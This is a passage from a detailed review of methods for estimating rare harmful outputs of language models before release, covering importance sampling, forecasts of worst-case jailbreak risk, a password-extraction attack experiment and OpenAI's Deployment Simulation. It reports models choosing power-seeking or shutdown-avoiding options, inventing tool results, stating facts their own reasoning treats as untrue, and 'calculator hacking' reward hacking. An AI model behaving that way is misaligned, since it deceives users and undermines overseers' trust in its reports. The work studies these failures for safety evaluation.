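Yang and colleagues tested a related method on events rare enough to raise this problem. They trained the copy by changing the model's own parameters, and they chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as a particular token appearing in the output. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, 95% of repeated estimates from 128 samples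 each were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for such events. This is good evidence that sampling from an altered copy can work at very low probabilities. But the events were not harmful answers, and the larger of the two models tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

### Weights that multiply over a long answer

The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences between two models can add up to an enormous weight. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule for how many samples this takes. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a rare harm, the divergence is

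D = average of log [P(a | harmful) / Q(a)],

where P(a | harmful) is the original model's probability of answer a given that its answer is harmful, Q(a) is the proposal's probability of that answer, and the average is over the harmful answers that the original model gives. The number of samples needed is roughly e^D.

Plain sampling is the special case where Q is the original model. The ratio is then 1/p for every harmful answer, where p is the elicitation probability, so D = log(1/p) and the rule gives 1/p samples. Plain sampling finds one harmful answer on average in that many samples.

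If the proposal differs from the original's harmful answers by 0.01 nats per token (the nat is the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1, and the rule gives about three samples. At 1,000 tokens, the divergence is 10 and the rule gives about 22,000 samples. At that length, the proposal is worth using only for events rarer than about one in 22,000, because plain sampling is at least as efficient for more common ones. At 0.02 nats per token, the rule gives about 485 million samples for a 1,000-token answer.

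A simplified case shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose every answer from the proposal is harmful, the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution, and the divergence is 10 nats. The weights still average to the true rate, but the median weight is only 1/22,000 of it. Half of the average comes from answers weighted at more than 22,000 times the true rate, which appear only about four times per million samples. A test of 22,000 samples has a 92% chance of containing none of them, and its estimate is then usually less than half the true rate.

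The rule therefore gives only an order of magnitude. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that its precision depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies, and in this example one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 90. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, consider how much a typical harmful answer from the original model would add to the estimate if the proposal produced it. They show that the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if that amount becomes negligible compared with the true rate.

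An evaluator who already has some harmful answers from the original model, perhaps from plain sampling, can test this condition by computing the weight each answer would have had under the proposal. If any one answer would have doubled the estimate, the sample is too small or the proposal is poor.

The usual error bar is less reliable here because it depends on the same weights as the estimate. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, an analyst samples sets of 100 tosses of a fair coin and weights them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. As the sample grew to a million sets, the standard deviation computed from it stayed fairly small, even when the actual error was large. They suggest accepting the estimate only if the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. They also show that this check can fail when almost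 all possible outcomes have the same small weight and one very rare outcome has half of the total. The estimate then passes easily until that outcome is sampled.

### Harmful answers that the copy never gives

The estimate usually leaves out harmful answers that the proposal almost never produces, like the missed failure regions in engineering. Mixing keeps these answers possible, but their probability can still be too low for them to appear in the sample.

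Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Half the time it agrees to help, and half the time it begins with a refusal but provides the information anyway. A copy altered to refuse less would produce many answers of the first kind and very few of the second. With equal mixing and a switch after ten tokens, the second kind would keep at least 1/1,024 of its original probability, but that could be as low as one in 20 million. A test of 1,000 samples would then almost certainly miss these answers and give about half the true rate. The effective sample size could again look fine. Comparing the result with 10,000 plain samples wouldn't help, because they would contain only about one harmful answer, too few to detect an error of a factor of two.

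Yang and colleagues warn that a sample's weights cannot show whether the proposal covers harmful answers nobody has seen. They consider false negatives in the training signal more damaging than false alarms, because a false negative can steer the copy away from a whole class of harm. Combining several differently altered copies might help, as in engineering.

### Rewording the query

An accurate estimate for one query can still say little about the risk from people who ask for the same thing in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. They then estimated the elicitation probability of every version. Rewording often changed it by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording and the riskiest of the 25 rewrites had these estimates:

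| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the effect of rewording a request. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 samples for each of 100 requests, both in the original wording and in the version with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These samples came from the original models, so the increase does not depend on the altered copies or their weights.

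The size of the largest changes is less certain, because the estimates for the original wordings are often too low to verify. Some of the rewrites also change the request a little. For example, one leaves out the second of two questions about starving a dog without being noticed. A shorter or vaguer request might be more likely to get an answer.

Even so, the result matters for how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of samples among queries. Suppose Phi-4 gives harmful answers 19% of the time to one wording in 25 and never to the others. The average over the 25 wordings is 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. By Miller's variance formula, asking 10,000 different wordings once each would estimate this average with a variance about 185 times lower than asking ten wordings 1,000 times each. Sampling one query many times is useful for finding a very low elicitation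 probability, but that probability can have almost no effect on the overall rate if a few other wordings are risky. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the worst risk among queries they have not tested.

### Rare outputs without an altered copy

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain method that leaves the model unchanged. Their algorithm starts with one completion, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the new version based on a score, favoring extreme values. The model's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, so the method needs only the text of the completions. Dorman and colleagues combine runs that favor extreme scores to different degrees to recover how common each score is under ordinary sampling.

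They tested this by having TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, continue a story about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens. One of their scores was a readability index, with higher values for text that is harder to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, the method reached scores with probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling reached. Some of the extreme completions repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, yet the model assigned them fairly high probability.

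Dorman and colleagues had no independent check on their estimates for the rarest scores. When they compared the full runs with the first half of each, some of the lowest probability estimates differed by almost their own size, and they claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues on events with known probabilities, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. Small edits rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated kind of rare output. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, but a harmful answer often can't be recognised as harmful until it is complete.

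### Access, conversations and reasoning

The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights (its internal parameters), both to steer the copy and to compute probabilities. For a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer trusts can use the method. They suggest that a future version might need only the probabilities of possible next tokens and the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

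The experiments cover single questions to models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. The same formula applies to a reasoning model if the weight includes both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning adds many tokens. At a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, 10,000 tokens give a total of 100 nats, which requires about 10⁴³ samples.

One possible remedy is to ignore how the model reached its answer. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) treats reasoning and tool calls as intermediate steps and tries to estimate the probability of the final output averaged over all of them. It approximates this average with a single sample of the steps, and the approximation could be badly wrong for rare harm. Suppose a model complies only after an unusual line of reasoning that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but then complies every time. An estimate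 based on that line of reasoning alone would put the probability of complying at 100% instead of 0.01%.

Conversations raise a different problem, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Angell and colleagues propose using a simulated user, though they have not tested this. If the same simulated user talks to both versions of the model, the probabilities of the user's messages cancel out, so the weight depends only on the model's own tokens. But any difference between simulated and real users would still bias the estimate.

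## Forecasting a large deployment from a small set of queries

Precise estimates for the queries in a test set don't cover the many other queries users will send. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast the risk from the worst of these. The evaluator measures the elicitation probability of each test query, plots the highest probabilities against their rarity, and extends the trend to the size of the deployment.

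Forecasting from a small set of queries uses information that an ordinary test doesn't record. If a model refuses 100 jailbreaks, an ordinary test records 100 passes. But one of those jailbreaks may have had a one-in-a-million chance of working and another a one-in-10,000 chance, and the spread of these probabilities gives some idea of what the next 100,000 jailbreaks will contain.

### Three measures of risk in a deployment

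Jones and colleagues define three quantities for a deployment of n queries, where e(x) is again the elicitation probability of query x:

- Worst-query risk is the highest e(x) among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose e(x) exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once, or 1 − (1 − e(x₁)) × (1 − e(x₂)) × … × (1 − e(xₙ)).

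If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is tiny and the behaviour frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the other 99,999 are harmless, the aggregate risk and the worst-query risk are both 63%.

Averaged over the random choice of queries, aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 100% for almost any model in mass use. None of the three measures reflects severity. The worst query may account for most of the average elicitation probability or hardly affect it.

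### Fitting the line

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has a higher elicitation probability. A deployment of n queries contains one such query on average, so Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the worst-query risk. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires extrapolation.

A straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually pass 100%. The method therefore converts each one to a score,

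s = −log(−log e(x)),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with the elicitation probability and has no upper or lower limit, so every point on the line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score s is a straight line, a × s + b. The slope a is negative because fewer queries exceed a higher score. One query in n exceeds the score that corresponds to Q(n), so

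log(1/n) = a × s + b, and therefore s = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b in the brackets, which is a sign error.

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line becomes straight in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with the steady improvement of language models as developers train them with more computation, but the analogy is only suggestive. In the main follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out that the line is not straight for scores with a normal, log-normal, Pareto or bounded distribution.

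To fit the line, the evaluator ranks the m test queries by score and estimates that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest. The evaluator then finds a and b by ordinary least squares on the ten highest scores. With 1,000 test queries, the fractions for these ten scores range from about one in 100 to one in 1,000.

For example, suppose the line passes through an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the top query in 1,000. Then −log e(x) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Because the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in queries divides this quantity by 1.5 again.

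| Number of queries | −log of the elicitation probability | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. With the printed sign, the formula would give about 99% for the top query in 100, but the line is supposed to give one in a million.

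### How much depends on ten points

In this example, the score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in queries. If the rise were 20% larger and the point at 1,000 queries stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 3.1% instead of 1.7%. If it were 20% smaller, the forecast would be 0.8%.

Behaviour frequency is far more sensitive to the line's slope. The evaluator estimates the frequency by extending the line until it reaches the threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the estimate is about one query in 2.4 billion. It becomes one in 210 million if the slope is 20% steeper, or one in 94 billion if it is 20% shallower.

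With only ten points, an error of 20% is small. Schwarzer and Niekum's formulas imply that even when the true tail is exactly straight, the standard deviation of the fitted rise is more than half the true rise. A fitted rise of half the true one would give 0.2% for the top query in 100,000, and a fitted rise of 1.5 times the true one would give 6.5%.

The fitted line also tends to be too steep, for two reasons. On a logarithmic scale, the top query in a test of 1,000 is on average rarer than one in 1,000, so the plot puts it too close to the other points. The method also regresses rarity on score and then solves for score, which gives a steeper line than regressing score on rarity. With an exactly straight tail, 44 test queries and a deployment of 891 queries, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 2.7 times as large. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this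 bias, but most of the noise remains.

### Results for dangerous substances and misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and used them to forecast the worst-query risk in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

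A second experiment used about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for a particular job. With these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose that option.

The table shows the average error in powers of ten, with the corresponding factor in brackets.

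| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 (47 times) | 2.4 (235 times) |
| Substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 (19 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |
| Misaligned choices, worst-prompt risk | 0.06 (1.1 times) | 0.12 (1.3 times) |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 (11 times) | 4.1 (12,500 times) |

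For the substances, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline's error hardly fell. The baseline depends mostly on typical queries, and extra typical queries provide little information about the worst ones.

Easy cases partly explain the very small errors for misaligned choices. A forecast is most useful when no test prompt has passed 50%, and in those cases the error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when Jones and colleagues averaged the model's choices over ten questions.

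The line underestimated the worst-query risk for the substances in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, the share they expect from an unbiased method. But even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would count as an underestimate 63% of the time, because the highest of n elicitation probabilities exceeds Q(n) that often. Compared with 63%, the line's 34% shows that its forecasts were clearly too high on average, which agrees with Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but the 34% figure is not evidence that the method is accurate.

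The evidence is thinnest for the largest deployments. Jones and colleagues had 100,000 queries per substance, so they could check a forecast for 50,000 or more queries against only one deployment set for each substance and model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, and their experiments covered at most three.

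### One fixed answer instead of all harmful answers

Most of these results for dangerous substances come from the single-pass shortcut mentioned earlier rather than from sampled answers. The worst-query and aggregate risks are for one fixed sentence about each substance. For chlorine gas, that sentence names bleach as an ingredient. For behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues used the probability of the key word alone, given the query and the words before it in the sentence.

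The fixed sentence's probability is too low because it leaves out other wordings, while the key word's probability can be too high because it is calculated as if the model had already begun to comply. If a model agrees to help once in 10,000 attempts and then nearly always names the ingredient, the key word has a probability near 100%. That figure is right for an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer, but about 10,000 times too high for anyone else.

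An evaluator can't correct the first error by multiplying the forecast by the number of possible wordings. If 1,000 wordings of the harmful answer were equally likely, the top query in 100 in the worked example would have a true elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the top query in 1,000 would have 10%. A line through these points gives 77% for the top query in 100,000, whereas multiplying the earlier forecast of 1.7% by 1,000 would give an impossible 1,700%. An accurate forecast for one sentence therefore doesn't show how accurate the forecast for harmful answers would be.

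Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check with sampled answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries per substance 100 times, or 500 times if very few queries produced any harmful answers. An answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. They included only substances for which the first 100 queries all had elicitation probabilities below 50%. They forecast deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

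The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. Among cases where the worst query in the deployment passed 50% but none in the test did, 75% of forecasts were also above 50%. This figure ignores false alarms, so a forecast that was always above 50% would have scored 100%.

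The check doesn't cover very rare behaviour, because 100 answers per query are too few to measure an elicitation probability much below 1%. Sampling noise can also look like the growth the method is meant to predict. If all 10,000 queries had an elicitation probability of exactly 1%, the highest estimate from 100 answers each would be about 6% or 7%, and it would be lower in a smaller set of queries. This noise affects both the forecast and the result it is compared with. Searching for a key word is also a crude way to identify harmful answers, since a refusal that warns against mixing bleach with other cleaners would count as harmful.

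Even this limited check took at least a million answers per substance. Jones and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping queries that are unlikely to reach the top ten, or by importance sampling. Angell and colleagues, whose altered copies of a model reduce the computation needed for such estimates, propose using them in this method instead of a fixed sentence.

### A cheap red-teaming model or a costly one

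One experiment directly compares many cheap attempts with fewer costly ones. Red-teamers look for queries that make a model misbehave, often using another model to write them. Jones and colleagues gave an imagined red-teamer a budget for 10,000 to 90,000 queries written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same money could buy fewer queries from the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 10, 20, 50 or 100 times the price. The aim was to find the query with the highest probability of producing the fixed sentence.

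The red-teamer first got 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, fitted a line to each set, and chose the model with the higher forecast for the full budget. In the worked example, the cheap model reaches 0.01% with 1,000 queries and 0.2% with 10,000. If the other model costs ten times as much per query, it must reach more than 0.2% with 1,000 queries to be the better choice. At 100 times the price, it must reach more than 1.7%. In one case from the experiment, Sonnet's queries were more dangerous and improved faster as their number grew, but Haiku was still the right choice because the budget bought ten times as many of its queries.

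The forecast led to the right choice in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' best queries differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

The 54% means that neither many cheap queries nor a few costly ones was usually better. The forecast improved on 54% only modestly, and many of the 223 settings probably share queries and differ only in price or budget, so they provide less evidence than 223 independent trials would. The red-teamer's errors often made little difference, since the two options were close in many settings.

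The trial queries are also expensive. At a price ratio of ten, 1,000 from each model cost as much as 11,000 Haiku queries, more than the smallest budget in the experiment. The red-teamer can keep any good queries found in the trial, but will have little budget left to allocate.

### Queries unlike those in the test

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployed ones. Even when that is true, the test can miss a rare and more dangerous kind of query by chance. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a new style of jailbreak that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none. The ten test points could then lie perfectly on a line, and the forecast for the top query in 100,000 would still be 1.7%, as in the worked example. But a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five of the new jailbreaks, so its worst-query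 risk would almost certainly be at least 50%.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed an experiment around this problem. They instructed a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret and measured how likely each prompt was to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained attack strings that an algorithm had optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. Forecasts of how likely the worst deployment prompt was to extract the password were typically off by a factor of nearly 60.

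They found a similar failure with real prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for every model, by a factor of 5 to 246. These factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst, so they exaggerate the usual error. Model size made no consistent difference.

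Forecasts can also be too high, as the average forecast was for four of five other scores that Schwarzer and Niekum computed on WildChat data, including reply length and a toxicity rating. They think some of these scores approach a natural maximum, where the real values level off but the line keeps rising. An evaluator therefore can't add a fixed safety margin and assume it covers the error.

The forecast can be much worse if the deployed queries come from a different distribution than the test queries. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error in the password experiment grew from a factor of nearly 60 to about 5,000. They also prove that two distributions of queries can be arbitrarily similar by a standard measure and still have very different worst queries if the deployment is large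 enough, so a general resemblance between a test set and real traffic does not guarantee a good forecast.

Users who adapt create such a difference deliberately. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who write all their queries in advance, but real attackers can revise the attempts that fail and share the ones that work. A successful jailbreak may therefore go from one query in 20,000 to one in 100 within days, an increase the forecast does not account for.

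### Predictions for unseen paraphrases

Angell and colleagues made a related prediction with their estimates for reworded harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded queries to a test set and 70% to a deployment set. Let F(τ) be the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ. The predicted chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

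They report that these predictions closely matched the deployment set at different thresholds.

This is a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Because the split was by query, nearly every request appeared in both sets with different wordings. The estimates for both sets also came from the same altered copies of the models, so any bias in those copies would largely cancel out in the comparison.

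The formula doesn't extrapolate either. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds a threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance of exceeding it is zero for a deployment of any size. By the rule of three, though, up to 0.13% of queries could still exceed it. At that rate, a deployment of 5,400 queries would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. A straight-line fit gives a non-zero answer here, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

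### Changing the model or the queries

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of about 3 on the toxic WildChat prompts.

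In their first attempt on those prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models they checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts and mostly wrote asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as successes, and they recommend checking a trained model with measurements that were not used in training.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid extrapolation by defining an artificial distribution of prompts. They draw random numbers and convert them into strings of tokens using the internal vocabulary map of a second language model. Small changes in the numbers lead from one prompt to another, so multilevel splitting can move step by step towards prompts with more extreme results. The method needs only the tested model's answers and can work with as few as 200.

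Eshra and colleagues applied the method to extremely long answers and endless repetition, both of which waste computing time, in ten open-weight models. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers. The estimated probabilities varied considerably with the choice of second model, because each second model defines a different distribution of prompts. They therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

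Estimating how often harmful outputs occur in actual use requires test queries that resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest taking them from past usage or a small beta test, and repeating the forecast after release as new queries arrive. The updated forecast could then include a new kind of jailbreak, but only after someone had used it.

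## Replaying real conversations before release

A developer already has what Jones and colleagues recommend as a source of test queries, namely the conversations people had with its last model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which replays real ChatGPT conversations with a model that the public can't use yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

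1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Have an automated judge label every answer, using fixed instructions for each category. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
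5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare.

### Which parts are faithful

The replay uses real conversations and has the new model write a full sampled answer to each, whereas many tests approximate both the contexts and the answers. Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one fixed sentence instead of sampling full answers.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 in the second half of March 2026, Williams and colleagues used real users' conversations with GPT-5.2 from six to fifteen weeks earlier. They included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may well prefer Temporary Chats. The comparison after release can't show whether this matters, because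 it leaves out the same traffic.

Only one answer in each replayed conversation comes from the new model. That would be enough to estimate the rate if the conversations up to that point were the ones the new model will really have. But the old model wrote the earlier answers, which introduces error. For example, if the new model tends to reinforce a user's delusions a little more with every message, the replay would start from too few conversations that had already gone wrong. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

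The replays ran in a reconstruction of ChatGPT's real environment. They used different software from the real product, and the results of ChatGPT's web searches and other tools change from day to day.

The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. It labeled both the replays and the real traffic, so many of its mistakes appear in both. An accurate forecast therefore predicts how often the judge will flag an answer, which may differ from how often answers are harmful.

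### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The judge checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and the rest mostly concern deception, such as making up a tool's result.

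Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasting methods. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The other uses difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already reports results on such prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

The comparison with difficult prompts covers nine content categories and three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction of the change right in 12 of these, while the difficult prompts got it right in 7.

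That gap is partly due to how the study counted ties. In the three of the 13 cases that involved extremist content, the difficult prompts drew no extremist answers from either the old or the new model. The study treated this as a prediction of no change and counted it as a miss. Without these cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as guessing.

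Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the real rates ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000 answers, and any forecast that separates common categories from rare ones will correlate strongly with them. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast that simply reuses GPT-5.2's real rates. The median error was also about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

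### No better than assuming no change

The formal test gave the same result. Williams and colleagues scored the replay and the no-change forecast by how improbable each made the real counts, then took the difference between the two scores in each of the 20 categories. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one. They therefore flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination, about a million in all, and counted how often the average favoured the replay at least as much as the actual average did. This happened in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the replay was better overall.

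The replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The average depended mostly on three categories:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 | Replay |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 | No change |
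| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | No change |

The score gives common categories more weight, so a 2.5-fold error on made-up facts worsened the replay's score more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The score also doesn't account for severity, so a rare but dangerous category would hardly affect it.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. They reasonably see the large changes as the ones that matter for a release decision. But splitting the categories this way favours the replay, because a forecast of no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. An evaluator also doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

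Readers of the press coverage could easily miss this result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% figures for the direction of change (12 and 7 out of 13) but omits the comparison with assuming no change.

### How blind the forecasts were

A forecast is most convincing if nobody can adjust it after seeing the outcome. On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. The two weeks of traffic used for the comparison had already ended, but nobody on the team looked at the measurements until the next day.

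The main results use the April forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, the team also found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other, a copying error, put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which made the assumption of no change look worse.

| Version | Replay against no change | Replay against difficult prompts |
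|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April forecasts, after release | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts that existed before release therefore did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the last result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmation. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), just calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered.

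I see no sign that the update was made to fit the outcome. It left the categories, the tests and the scoring rule unchanged. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March version.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which was a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers intended.

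Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay conversations with GPT-5, and concluded that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example and an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common than any other misaligned behaviour in the study.

The forecast was that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so the forecast suggested a sixfold drop, but the rate tripled.

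Chance can't explain why the replays underestimated the real rate. In about 200,000 replays, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to roughly three flagged answers, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This splits the error in two:

forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate).

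The first factor compares the same model in the same replay software on two sets of conversations, so it isolates the error from using older conversations. This includes error from changes in what users ask and from the old model's earlier answers. The second factor compares replayed and real answers to the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the environment.

If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Other large errors followed the same pattern. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the replay used different software from the real product, a difference they say they have since fixed.

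This is good news for the method if they are right, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next month. But the developer can separate the two errors only after release, when the new conversations exist. The errors can also cancel out. If the old conversations halve the estimated rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be right by accident, and fixing the environment will make the forecast worse.

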